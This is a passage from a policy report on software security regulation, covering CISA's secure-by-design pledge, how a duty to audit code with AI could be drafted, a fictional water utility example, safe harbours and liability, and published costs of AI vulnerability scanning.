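| Flaw records | Prompt CVE records for serious flaws, stating the type of flaw and the product | The records themselves |
| Evidence of intrusion | Logs that let customers see whether someone has broken in | Published rules on what the logs include |

The pledge's goal of reducing whole classes of flaw differs most from code auditing. In an SQL injection attack, for example, someone types database commands into a form, and a badly written program passes them to its database as its own. An auditor can find such faults one by one, but a company can also require its programmers to use parametrised queries, which keep commands separate from user input. This removes faults that nobody has found yet and prevents new ones.

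Companies decide how to meet each goal and how to demonstrate progress. They may start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. A company that makes no measurable progress is only "encouraged" to tell CISA what it tried and what went wrong. The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA says it "does not enforce nor verify" compliance. Federal suppliers face a somewhat stricter system because they may have to sign an attestation about how they develop their software.

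### Who signed, and who reported

Sixty-eight companies signed the pledge at its launch on 8 May 2024, and 248 had signed about six months later. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reported about 300 signatories in April 2025. By July 2026 CISA listed 367, according to *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) by Bright Defense, which sells security assessments.

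Far fewer companies can be shown to have reported results. Jack Cable, who helped to run the programme at CISA, said in The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that he knew of about 15 reports with concrete, measurable progress when the first signatories still had six months of their first year left. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, a page that links to companies' accounts, lists only ten companies. It omits Okta, Google, Sophos and the password-manager company Dashlane, which also published reports. Bugcrowd, a signatory that sells vulnerability-reporting programmes, complained after six months that many signatories had yet to share any tangible progress. There is no complete count, so the share of signatories that ever reported is unknown.

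Some of the published results are substantial. In The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*, Amazon Web Services said that since April 2024, nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in multi-factor login for the first time. In July, the company began requiring it for administrator accounts. Microsoft began requiring multi-factor login for its Azure cloud service and two related products that October. It also started publishing CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services. The pledge didn't require this because Microsoft repairs those flaws itself and customers have nothing to install.

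Fortinet, which makes firewalls, switched on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and said customers had installed more patches as a result, but gave no figure. Okta, which manages logins for other companies, found that 91% of its customers' administrators used multi-factor login and set itself a target of 100%. A year after signing, Okta (2025) reported it had also tightened the default settings for new customers.

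The pledge was voluntary for vendors, but some of its clearest results came from vendors imposing security measures on their customers. Amazon and Microsoft made a safer login method compulsory, and Fortinet made updates automatic.

### Why nobody can say how much the pledge changed

Companies that already met the goals risked the least by signing. On the day Amazon signed, its security chief said the company was "well aligned" with the pledge. Fortinet had already eliminated default passwords and published a disclosure policy, and Sophos already required multi-factor login for all users. Google's *7 ways we’re incorporating security by design into our products and services* traces the company's progress on multi-factor login back to 2010. Comparing signatories with other companies would therefore partly measure which companies were already careful.

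The timing also makes it hard to credit the pledge with these changes. Amazon's count of new enrolments starts in April 2024, a month before the pledge existed, and Microsoft's reforms are part of a security programme that began in November 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reports 92% Adoption Rate for Phishing-Resistant MFA Among Corporate Users* gives a high figure for logins that resist fake sign-in pages, but it covers Microsoft's own employees, whereas the pledge concerns customers. Snowflake, a data company on CISA's progress page, announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025. In 2024 intruders had used stolen passwords to take data from many of its customers, which gave the company a strong reason to act regardless of the pledge.

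Companies also measured different things. Amazon's 700,000 is a number of customers, Okta's 91% is a share of administrators, and Fortinet's claim about patches has no number. Sophos told The Record it had achieved the "core requirements" of all seven goals. In July 2025, according to Bright Defense, it said it had not fully realised every goal. Both statements may be true, since most of the goals have no fixed end point.

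Cable said that CISA wanted a civil-society organisation to assess companies' progress independently, because it did not want to both run the pledge and judge the results. CISA also intended to publish its own assessment. Neither assessment appears to have been published.

Data on attacks give rough evidence of what the pledge achieved. Cyble, a security company, used CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities to identify eleven vendors and projects with at least five additions in 2025. Six had signed the pledge: Microsoft, Cisco, Fortinet, Google, Ivanti and Citrix. Four others, Apple, D-Link, Oracle and SonicWall, were not on CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* when it had 267 names, though some may have joined since. The eleventh is the Linux kernel, which no single company makes. Microsoft's additions rose from 36 in 2024 to 39 in 2025. The number fell for Ivanti and Palo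 Alto Networks, which had signed, and for Adobe and VMware, which were not on the list of 267.

These figures don't show that the pledge failed. Attackers prefer widely used products, so Microsoft would probably have the most exploited flaws however well it wrote its code. Many of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 were in software that companies had written years before signing. Counting all published flaws would be no better, because a company that looks harder and reports more honestly will publish more of them. CISA warned that successful signatories might see a rise in published flaws at first.

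Two of the goals would be fairly easy to test, since anyone can check whether a vendor has a disclosure policy and whether its CVE records state the type of flaw. A researcher could compare signatories with similar companies before and after May 2024. Cable said CISA was collecting this kind of data, but no such comparison seems to be public.

### The programme after 2024

Cable left CISA in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. In March BSA, the main software trade group, asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it did not name the pledge. On 21 April the programme's other two leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced they were leaving under the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer. According to CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind ‘Secure by Design’ resign*, CISA's acting director said the agency's approach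 would evolve but its commitment to the principles remained steadfast.

CISA lost about a third of its staff in the administration's first year, and with them expertise in promoting secure software, according to *US cybersecurity agency CISA reportedly in dire shape*. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* that in October 2026 the agency was still recovering from the cuts.

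The pledge has survived in a reduced form. CISA kept adding signatories, and in December 2025 it still described secure by design as one of its initiatives. In 2024, officials planned to add eliminating certain "bad practices" to signatories' duties in the second year, but Bright Defense still counted the same seven goals in July 2026.

In August 2026 CISA published a review of vulnerabilities from fiscal years 2024 and 2025. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in the exploited-flaws catalogue came from types of weakness that had been common nearly every year since 2019. CISA blamed company culture and slow adoption of secure design. The review shows how much work remained after more than two years of campaigning. It reveals little about the pledge's later effect, because the period it covers ended in September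 2025, a few months after the first signatories' year was up.

CISA does not appear to have created an AI version of the pledge. The nearest federal successor is Gold Eagle, which collects and ranks flaws in software already in use. Geller found no sign of CISA in the government's latest AI security project (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026).

Some of the work has moved outside government. MeriTalk reported that Lord and Zabierek joined the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in July 2025, and that Cable was by then running Corridor, the AI coding-security company. Lord and Zabierek started their own software safety organisation in November 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*). CIS, a non-profit that publishes security standards, and the industry group SAFECode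 have updated a guide to assessing secure development to cover AI.

### Was it a cheap success or an empty promise?

Supporters can fairly say that the pledge spread quickly and cost the government little. Three senior advisers led the effort, and within six months about 250 companies had signed up to its seven goals. Timothy Chick of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute told ReversingLabs that organisations are more likely to do what they have publicly promised, and that others follow once a few leaders have signed. His reasoning is plausible, but he offered no measurements of this pledge.

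There is some direct evidence that the pledge influenced companies. Okta said that preparing for it led the company to find exceptions in its default settings, which it then planned to close. Dashlane's *Turning Secure by Design into Reality* describes the pledge as a compass for the company's security plans. CISA also held monthly technical meetings where about 150 people heard how other signatories had met a goal. Cable thought the meetings had helped make CVE records for cloud flaws more normal. These accounts come from people with a stake in the programme's success, but they describe specific changes, and it is reasonable to think the pledge sped up some work companies already intended to do.

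Critics are right that nothing happened to companies that signed the pledge and then did nothing. CISA kept these companies on its list of signers so that customers could see who had failed to report. That might have embarrassed them if CISA's record of reports had been complete, but the record omits Okta and Google, so customers cannot infer much from a company's absence.

Microsoft, Cisco, Fortinet, Ivanti and Citrix, whose products attackers constantly exploit, all signed the pledge, so the other common criticism, that the vendors most in need of improvement stayed out, is only partly true. Many signatories sell security products, while many small and medium-sized developers have not joined. The pledge also excluded physical products, even though software runs everything from cars to the electrical grid, as Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, pointed out (McKay,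 2024). Siemens and Honeywell, two large makers of industrial control equipment, were not among the 267 signatories. The pledge therefore covered a water company's office software much better than the controllers that run its pumps.

A pledge to use AI code auditing would probably attract the same kind of company as CISA's 2024 pledge. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already run such tools on their own code, so their signatures would change little. Their reports could be useful, though, if every signatory had to publish the same few figures, such as the number of confirmed flaws, the time taken to patch them and the share of customers who installed the patches. If signatories also gave the figures for the year before they signed, the pledge's effect would be easier to estimate than it was in 2024. CISA could revise the pledge every year as the models improve, without waiting for a new law.

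The pledge could not supply the money or staff that a small vendor needs to handle the findings, and a vendor that fell behind could stop reporting. Companies free to choose their own measures of progress would also be tempted to count scans instead of repairs. A hospital that depends on a vendor outside the pledge would be no better off unless it could write the same commitments into its purchase contract.

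## How could a duty to audit code with AI be written?

CISA's pledge let companies choose what to improve and how to demonstrate it. A law requiring AI audits would have to specify both in advance, and the three precedents are only partly helpful.

| | Year 2000 repair | Post-quantum migration | Secure-by-design pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault | Yes, software misread dates | Yes, a short list of vulnerable algorithms | Only for some goals, such as default passwords |
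| Testable end state | Yes, staff could set the clock past midnight and check the results | Yes, the system uses approved algorithms | Only for some goals, such as a published disclosure policy |
| Fixed date | 1 January 2000, which nobody could move | 2030 to 2035, dates that presidents chose and have already changed | One year after signing, with no penalty |
| Whom it bound | Federal agencies, brokers, banks and nuclear plants | Federal agencies, and some contractors under a rule still to come | Nobody |
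| Who paid | The systems' owners, with emergency money for agencies | Agencies, if Congress provides the money | The companies |
| How anyone checked | Progress reports, auditors and bank examiners | Inventories, plans, laboratory tests and GAO audits | Companies' own reports, which CISA did not verify |

Governments pushed hardest when they could describe what the completed work should look like. The SEC, for example, could threaten to close a brokerage because it had defined the fault and the firm could test for it. No such definition exists for an AI audit.

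### A duty that never finishes

If a law had required Mozilla to finish its audit of Firefox by March 2026, the company could have complied and still left in the code most of the 271 flaws that a stronger model found soon afterwards.

A law can replace the single deadline with a recurring duty to scan and a time limit for each flaw. If the limit starts when a tool issues a warning, a vendor with 300 warnings has 300 deadlines to meet, many of them for ordinary bugs. If it starts when the vendor confirms a flaw, the vendor can avoid the deadline by never confirming anything. A drafter could set two limits, for example 14 days to decide whether a warning is real and up to 90 days to supply a patch.

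CISA's June directive already ranks flaws by urgency, but its deadlines are for installing patches that already exist. An agency may manage that in three days, but a vendor can rarely write and test a patch for a pump controller that quickly. According to Inside Privacy, the directive's deadlines also change with the facts, so an agency that takes a vulnerable system off the internet may get longer to repair it. That flexibility is worth copying, and an audit law could shorten the deadline as soon as attackers start using a flaw.

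The law must also specify how thoroughly a company has to search. One possible test is a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one scan finds 40 real flaws, a second scan with a different tool finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The two scans found 50 separate flaws, so about ten probably remain, and a regulator might ask for another scan. But similar models tend to notice and miss the same flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The method can therefore show that a search was inadequate, but not that it was complete.

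### What a drafter has to decide

A legislature could put the duty on the operator, the vendor or the maintainers of open-source packages. Vendors can change the code and operators can install the patches, but volunteer maintainers might quit if they had a legal duty to audit. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts most of this burden on companies that sell products containing open-source code. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. An audit law could also require the manufacturer to confirm the flaw and check for an existing report before submitting its own, which would spare projects like curl some duplicate reports.

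The drafter then has to choose what to require:

| Requirement | Possible wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | "Scan each product yearly with a model on the approved list" | The list is out of date within months, and a scan repairs nothing |
| A process | "Maintain a documented programme of AI auditing, triage and repair" | A company can have excellent documents and poor software |
| A result | "Repair every confirmed serious flaw within 90 days" | A company that never looks has nothing to repair |

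A result rule is the most useful of these, but it also needs a minimum standard for the search. The regulator could publish test programs with planted flaws, replace them every year, and accept any method that finds a set share of the flaws. Skilled people using conventional tools could then qualify, as could a newly released model. Another problem with an approved list is that companies may be unable to get the tools on it. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and a law can't sensibly punish a vendor for lacking a tool it has no way to get.

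The *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026*, a bill about water utilities, is a useful model for deciding which code to cover (U.S. Senate, 2026). Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced it on 7 August 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Environment and Public Works. Inspectors would assess operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment, and any information technology connected to it. They would not assess a billing system on a separate network. An audit law with the same scope would start with the code whose flaws could hurt people.

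A yearly scan of the whole product is easy to administer, but software changes more often, so vendors could also scan the changed parts before each release. It is harder to write a rule for rescanning when a new model finds many more flaws than its predecessors. Under Executive Order 14409, the head of the NSA already decides which models have advanced cyber capabilities, and that decision could start a six-month period for rescanning. The test behind the decision is classified, so the government would have to publish at least the outcome. It would also need to stagger the rescans by sector so that vendors don't all send their findings to the same maintainers in the same month.

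Where equipment can't be patched, the law should let its operator use another safeguard, as power companies already can. A manager should sign the exemption, which should name the device and the safeguard and expire after a year or two unless the operator renews it. If exemptions didn't expire, an operator could file one form and keep using an unsafe controller for decades.

The last choice is whether the law should expire. An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider rules about a technology that changes every few months, but Congress may miss the deadline. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about threats, lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again for a few days from the end of January 2026, according to *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. A safer design would put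 the technical requirements in an annex that expires every two years and make the legal protections permanent.

### The duty applied to a water utility

Fairmead Water is a fictional utility that serves 40,000 people and employs two control engineers. A single vendor supplied its control system, which runs the pumps and doses the chlorine. A contractor programmed the pumping sequences and kept the files, so Fairmead holds no source code. The vendor's licence forbids reverse engineering, including reconstructing source code from the compiled program.

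Suppose a law requires every water system serving more than 3,300 people to audit its software with AI once a year and repair any flaws within 90 days. Fairmead hires a firm to run the audit. From outside, the tool finds a remote-access port left open, an outdated copy of Windows, and an odd response from the controllers that suggests a memory fault. The engineers close the port, and they update Windows after the vendor approves the new version. To confirm the memory fault, the tool would have to reconstruct the vendor's code, which Fairmead's lawyer refuses to allow.

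American copyright law has an exemption for good-faith security research, but the exemption doesn't release a customer from its contract. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors, though the contract may set conditions. It is unclear whether every security flaw counts as such an error.

So Fairmead sends the vendor an unconfirmed report. The vendor has no duty to reply. On day 91 Fairmead is in breach of the law because of code it cannot read or change. Thirty other utilities with the same controllers have paid for the same scan and sent the same report. The SEC narrowed its year 2000 rule for brokers to avoid this kind of result.

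A better draft would divide the work according to what each party can do:

1. A vendor that sells control systems to water utilities must audit each release before shipping it, and every version it still supports at least once a year.
2. Within 14 days of receiving a report, the vendor must decide whether the flaw is real and, if it is, tell affected customers how to protect themselves in the meantime. It must supply a patch within 90 days.
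3. The vendor must give its customers the date and method of the latest audit and the number of confirmed flaws still open.
4. A utility must list its devices and their software versions, check the settings it controls, and obtain copies of programs that contractors write for it.
5. A utility must install a security patch at the next planned shutdown, and within a year at the latest, or record another safeguard.
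6. A licence term that forbids customers or their advisers to test a product for security flaws has no effect.

Under this version of the duty, the vendor checks the odd response against the source code, confirms the fault and writes one patch for all 31 utilities. Fairmead's engineers are left with tasks they can finish, blocking the affected function at the firewall that week and installing the patch during the spring shutdown.

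Even this draft has gaps. A bankrupt vendor won't audit its code, so Fairmead would need the exemption for equipment that can't be patched and a date for replacing that equipment. A foreign vendor might leave the American water market rather than comply. A vendor with three programmers may struggle to meet the 90-day limit, although Fairmead should arguably worry about relying on such a vendor.

The Water Cyber Shield Act resembles clauses 4 and 5. It would require utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their cyber risks, review the assessment at least every five years, and schedule countermeasures. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would write baseline standards, which could differ by size and risk, and states could take over enforcement. But *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026), an outline from Senator Schiff's office, lists duties for utilities and their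 regulators and none for vendors of control systems. Five years is also a long time between reviews when AI models find far more flaws than they did a year earlier.

### Why companies fear reporting flaws

An audit produces a written list of weaknesses, and a company may reasonably worry about who else will read it. A regulator could treat the list as evidence of poor security. After a break-in, a customer's lawyer could use it to show that the company knew about the flaw. When Gold Eagle opened, a cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting flaws to it could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*).

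Contracts can also limit what companies share about vulnerabilities. The law firm Paul Hastings, in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, advises companies to check whether customer agreements restrict what they may share, and whether they could patch faster if they took part in the clearinghouse. Project Glasswing's terms also restricted sharing until May 2026, when Anthropic reportedly let its partners share what its Mythos model had found. According to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, smaller banks outside the project depend on partners such as JPMorgan to tell them about flaws in software they all use.

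The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. The 2015 information-sharing act provides one for companies that voluntarily share threat information, including security vulnerabilities. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a law firm's paper, explains that the act covers lawsuits over the sharing itself, antitrust claims, confidentiality and enforcement by regulators. The paper still advises companies to consult a lawyer if they are unsure that the act covers everything they do through Gold Eagle.

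The act's protections may also lapse. A stopgap keeps them in place only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks and utilities want Congress to extend them through 2035. Three dozen business groups back the request (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). A vendor deciding in early December whether to report a flaw therefore can't be sure the protections will still apply a week later.

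Congress wrote the 2015 act for voluntary sharing, so an audit law should expressly give compulsory reports the same protection. Protection still matters when reporting is compulsory, because a law can compel a scan much more easily than a thorough one. A company that expects every finding to turn up in court has a reason to use the weakest tool that qualifies.

The protection should cover the report but leave the company responsible for neglect. For example, a regulator could not fine Fairmead's vendor for disclosing a memory fault, and a plaintiff could not use the disclosure as proof of negligence. If the vendor missed its 90-day limit, it would lose the protection for that flaw. Anyone injured by the flaw could still sue and prove the case from other evidence. The 1998 law on year 2000 disclosures took a roughly similar approach. Like any safe harbour, this one would have the drawback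 of making it harder for plaintiffs to learn what the vendor had known.

Public bodies need an additional protection, because residents and journalists can request a city utility's records. The Water Cyber Shield Act would exempt utilities' submitted assessments from federal, state and local disclosure laws and require the state to store copies securely. Only sector-wide totals would become public. This would keep the assessments from attackers, but Fairmead's customers would not learn how their own utility had done.

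Independent researchers find many flaws too, but new AI legislation mostly does not address them. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of ten state bills on advanced AI. Although the bills regulate AI developers, the group, which promotes legal protection for researchers, expects them to discourage such research. A Michigan bill, for instance, treats a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk that developers must plan for. A cautious developer might respond by blocking legitimate testing as well.

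### Should the law compel anyone?

The economic argument for a mandate is that operators bear only part of the harm from an attack. Suppose a safeguard would cost Fairmead $50,000 a year and prevent an attack that has a 2% chance of happening in any year. The attack would cost the utility $1 million and the town $10 million in illness and closed businesses. Fairmead's own expected loss is $20,000 a year, so it would have no financial reason to buy the safeguard. The combined expected loss is $220,000 a year, more than four times the safeguard's cost. These figures are invented, but the gap between private and public loss is real for water, power and hospitals.

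Many operators also lack the means to act without help. In CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky write that some 45,000 American water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer. Many of these fall below what security specialists call the cyber poverty line, meaning they lack the money, staff and expertise to defend themselves. The article also says that about 80% of systems lack basic security practices. This is probably a rough estimate, as it appears to come from the sponsors of a bill to help rural utilities, whom SecurityWeek reports as saying that only 20% of systems are protected.

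Warnings and advice have had limited success. On 22 June 2026 the cyber agency heads of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told company boards to act within months, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. That summer, Iranian hackers attacked water systems in 12 states. Some companies that a law would bind already support national rules. The National Association of Water Companies said in a statement published by Senator Gallego's office that it had long supported national cybersecurity standards.

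But the Iranian attacks are weak evidence for requiring AI code audits, and much better evidence for requiring operators to maintain basic security. According to Kramer and colleagues, the hackers exploited poor basic security, and the government afterwards advised disconnecting control equipment from the internet and using strong passwords. An AI audit of the controllers' code would have been a slow and expensive way to reach that advice.

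Opponents of a mandate worry that it would lock in today's technology. Security rules can outlast the advice they were based on. Many organisations used to make staff change their passwords every few months. NIST advised against this in 2017 because people responded by choosing weak, predictable passwords, but some rules and auditors continued to require it. A statute that described the AI tools of 2026 would probably become outdated faster. This objection is strong against a rule that requires particular tools, but fairly weak against a time limit for repairs, which makes sense whatever tool finds the flaw.

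A mandate can also lead organizations to treat security as paperwork, as the SEC's 1998 charges over unfiled reports suggest. An inspector who asks how many confirmed flaws are still open, and for how long, is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

The burden on small organisations is the objection that should most influence the draft. Each hour that Fairmead's two engineers spend on an audit report is an hour they can't spend replacing a password or testing a backup pump. The water bill partly accounts for this. It would let the EPA set different standards for systems of different sizes, offer technical help on request, and add money to federal funds for utilities. Even so, it may be sensible to exempt the smallest systems from auditing altogether and require only a few basic protections.

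Some policymakers and analysts prefer cooperation. The Center for Data Innovation's *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) argues for a partnership between the government and AI companies. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said that operators must be able to use advanced American models responsibly and receive "the guidance and support necessary to do so", according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration in October to mandate safety standards and independent testing for AI models, but on defence they urged it to embrace AI, Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

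People also disagree about who should write the rules. The American Water Works Association, which represents water utilities, backed a 2024 House bill that would have an independent, non-federal body lead the development of cybersecurity requirements for the water sector (AWWA, *U.S. House representatives introduce legislation supporting a collaborative approach to cybersecurity*, 2024). The power industry already works roughly this way. Water utilities know their equipment better than the EPA does, but they would be setting their own standards.

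The arguments for mandatory audits are strongest for vendors of widely used control systems, since one audit protects many customers. For operators, the same arguments support duties to install patches and keep equipment off the internet.

### Subsidies, liability and purchasing rules

Governments could also encourage auditing without ordering it. Subsidies have the broadest political support. Senators Ruben Gallego and Tom Cotton, from opposite parties, back a bill that would provide grants and training for water utilities. Another bipartisan group would expand a programme that sends advisers, called circuit riders, to rural systems. The Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies has asked for federal resources, according to Water Finance & Management's *Sector applauds introduction of bipartisan water system resilience bill*. In Texas, the administration is running a pilot with security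 companies to look for weaknesses at no cost to the utilities.

A circuit rider is probably the most useful help for a town with one water engineer, because the adviser does some of the work. Grants often go to the utilities that have the staff to write a good application. A subsidy to Fairmead can't repair the vendor's code unless the government pays the vendor or the money comes with conditions for suppliers.

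A law could make vendors liable, since they can fix the code. President Biden's 2023 cybersecurity strategy asked Congress to stop software companies from disclaiming all responsibility in their contracts, and proposed a safe harbour for those that developed their products securely. Congress has not passed such a law. Jim Dempsey, who teaches cybersecurity law at Berkeley, suggested in a 2024 paper that vendors should be liable for well-known and easily avoided coding errors, with a safe harbour for harder-to-find flaws if they had followed good practice. AI auditing would shift some flaws from the second group to the first, because a model may now find in an afternoon flaws that took an expert months to find in 2024.

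The EU has gone further by revising its Product Liability Directive to treat software as a product. Member states must apply the revised directive to products sold from 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence, and a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply security updates. Only individuals can claim, so a resident made ill by contaminated water could sue the maker of the water utility's control system, but the utility could not recover its own losses.

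Courts might create a duty to audit without a new statute. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios then, but the court held the company responsible because the sets were cheap and would have prevented the loss. A judge could reason the same way about a vendor that never ran an inexpensive AI scan. But liability applies only after someone has suffered harm, and many victims could never prove which flaw the attacker used.

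Purchasing rules avoid that delay. Both the Biden and Trump administrations have used them, and in 2024 CISA published a guide encouraging customers to ask vendors about security before buying. FedRAMP is the strictest current example, since cloud companies that don't meet its new rules on handling flaws can lose their federal customers. As with encryption, federal purchasing will affect office software much more than pump controllers.

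Utilities, which do buy pump controllers, could set their own purchasing rules. One town can't dictate terms to a large vendor, but the 31 utilities with Fairmead's controllers could jointly refuse to renew their contracts unless the vendor agreed to the first three clauses of the redrafted law. State governments, which already help finance water systems, could make those clauses a condition of their loans. These requirements could begin with the next round of contracts, without waiting for Congress, but they would do little for equipment that nobody plans to replace before 2040.

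## What would it cost, and who would pay?

No government appears to have published an estimate of what it would cost to require AI audits of code. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost once a committee has approved it, and no committee appears to have approved a bill that requires AI audits. The office's estimates for other bills give little guidance. CBO (2026) estimated that a bill on AI-enabled financial crime would cost $1 million through 2031, but that bill requires only yearly reports. Edwards (2016) reported that the office expected one cybersecurity bill's requirement to update information systems to cost hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. An audit law would probably be more like the 2016 bill, because most of the work comes after the scan.

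### Adding up the parts

A simple formula covers the main yearly costs of auditing one product:

annual cost = scanning + findings × triage + real findings × fixing + patch releases × sites × installation

Suppose a vendor's control system runs at 50 sites and an hour of an engineer's time costs $100. These figures are illustrative.

| Part | Calculation | Cost | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
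| Scanning | One year's scanning | $40,000 | 5% |
| Triage | 400 findings × 2 hours × $100 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Fixing | 200 real findings × 16 hours × $100 | $320,000 | 38% |
| Installation | 4 releases × 50 sites × 20 hours × $100 | $400,000 | 48% |
| Total | | $840,000 | |

The vendor would pay $440,000 for scanning, triage and fixing, and each of the 50 customers would spend $8,000 on installation. Even if scanning were free, the total would only fall from $840,000 to $800,000.

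The formula leaves out the cost of lawyers, inspectors and replacing equipment that can't be patched. It also counts every release as a new cost, although the vendor may already issue two or three a year. Costs should fall after the first audit clears the backlog of old flaws, then rise again when a stronger model finds more.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) uses a similar model, which separates the cost of identifying possible flaws from the costs of confirming them, proving that they matter, preparing a fix, and reviewing and shipping it. The paper recommends dividing the total by the number of flaws that maintainers accept, since a tool that produces thousands of doubtful warnings looks cheap per warning. The model ends when the fix ships, so it leaves out customers' installation costs, which are the largest cost in the example above.

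### What a scan costs now

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives one of the most quoted prices, about $152 per task in the competition. A task was a single success, such as triggering or patching a flaw, so $152 is not the price of finding and fixing one. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the seven teams spent $359,000 altogether, $82,000 of it on language models and the rest on computing. They found 72 flaws, some of them planted, at about $5,000 each. A single team would have paid less, since all seven searched the same code.

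Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reports that 1,000 runs searching for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that if "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833 on average. Anthropic's several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost roughly $10,000.

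Some later figures are much lower. *Revelio* (June 2026), a paper on a tool that looks for memory faults, reports finding 19 previously unknown flaws for a total of $300, or about $16 each. Vaughan's *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* (2026) cites a test in which scans of one nine-file project with OpenAI's Codex Security cost between $1.46 and $8.54. The price depended on how long the agent reasoned, so a vendor can't work out its bill by counting lines of code.

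*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. The researchers all work for Snyk, which sells a conventional scanner that did well in the test. They ran several AI tools on 20 web applications containing 108 known flaws, and the cost per flaw found ranged from $0.47 to $21.92. Codex Security cost 35 times as much with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model as with the Luna model, and it found fewer flaws, 34 compared with 45. Part of that gap comes from strict scoring, which gave no credit when a tool placed a flaw more than two lines from its actual location.

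Each additional flaw also gets more expensive to find as a search goes on. Claude Code with the Opus 5 model found 81 of the 108 flaws for about $80. At a higher effort setting, it found 85 for about $164, so the four extra flaws cost around $21 each, compared with about $1 each for the first 81. These are single runs about a month apart, so the exact ratio isn't reliable. But a law that sets a minimum share of flaws to find would determine how much of this rising cost vendors have to pay.

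Continuous scanning costs far more than a single search. The security company Tenable, which tested Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing, estimated that using it continuously could cost $41,700 a month, or $500,000 a year, for each full-time employee (Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*). Anthropic now charges Claude Security customers only for the tokens (fragments of text) they use. A launch offer gives eligible customers up to $25,000 a month in credits through December 2026, which suggests that Anthropic expects some customers to use that much (Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*).

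It is hard to say how fast the cost of finding flaws is falling. The cost per flaw seems to have dropped from about $5,000 in August 2025 to $16 in June 2026, but the searches covered different programs and kinds of flaw. The strongest models also tend to cost more per token at release. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, according to Forrester's *OpenAI's Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*. A regulator could measure the trend by paying for the same search of the same code every six months.

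### Which assumption matters most

The example's other numbers also need checking against published ones. Pesoli and colleagues assume that confirming a report takes between half an hour and two hours, while Stenberg estimated hours to days for curl. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* gives 6 to 40 hours of engineering work per vulnerability. The share of findings that need a security fix could be as low as 20%, as in the first Firefox search, or as high as 94%, the share that outside firms confirmed for Anthropic, though the 94% includes duplicates.

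Contrast Security, which sells application security tools, estimated that scanning two million lines of code costs about $315 in tokens and triaging the results costs $128,000 (Smith, 2026, *Triaging AI Scanner Output Costs 400x More Than Running the Scan*). At the example's rates, $128,000 would pay for triaging 640 findings, a plausible number for a program that size. Companies that sell ways to reduce triage have a reason to stress its cost, but independent maintainers make the same complaint.

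The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | In the example | Lower value, new total | Higher value, new total |
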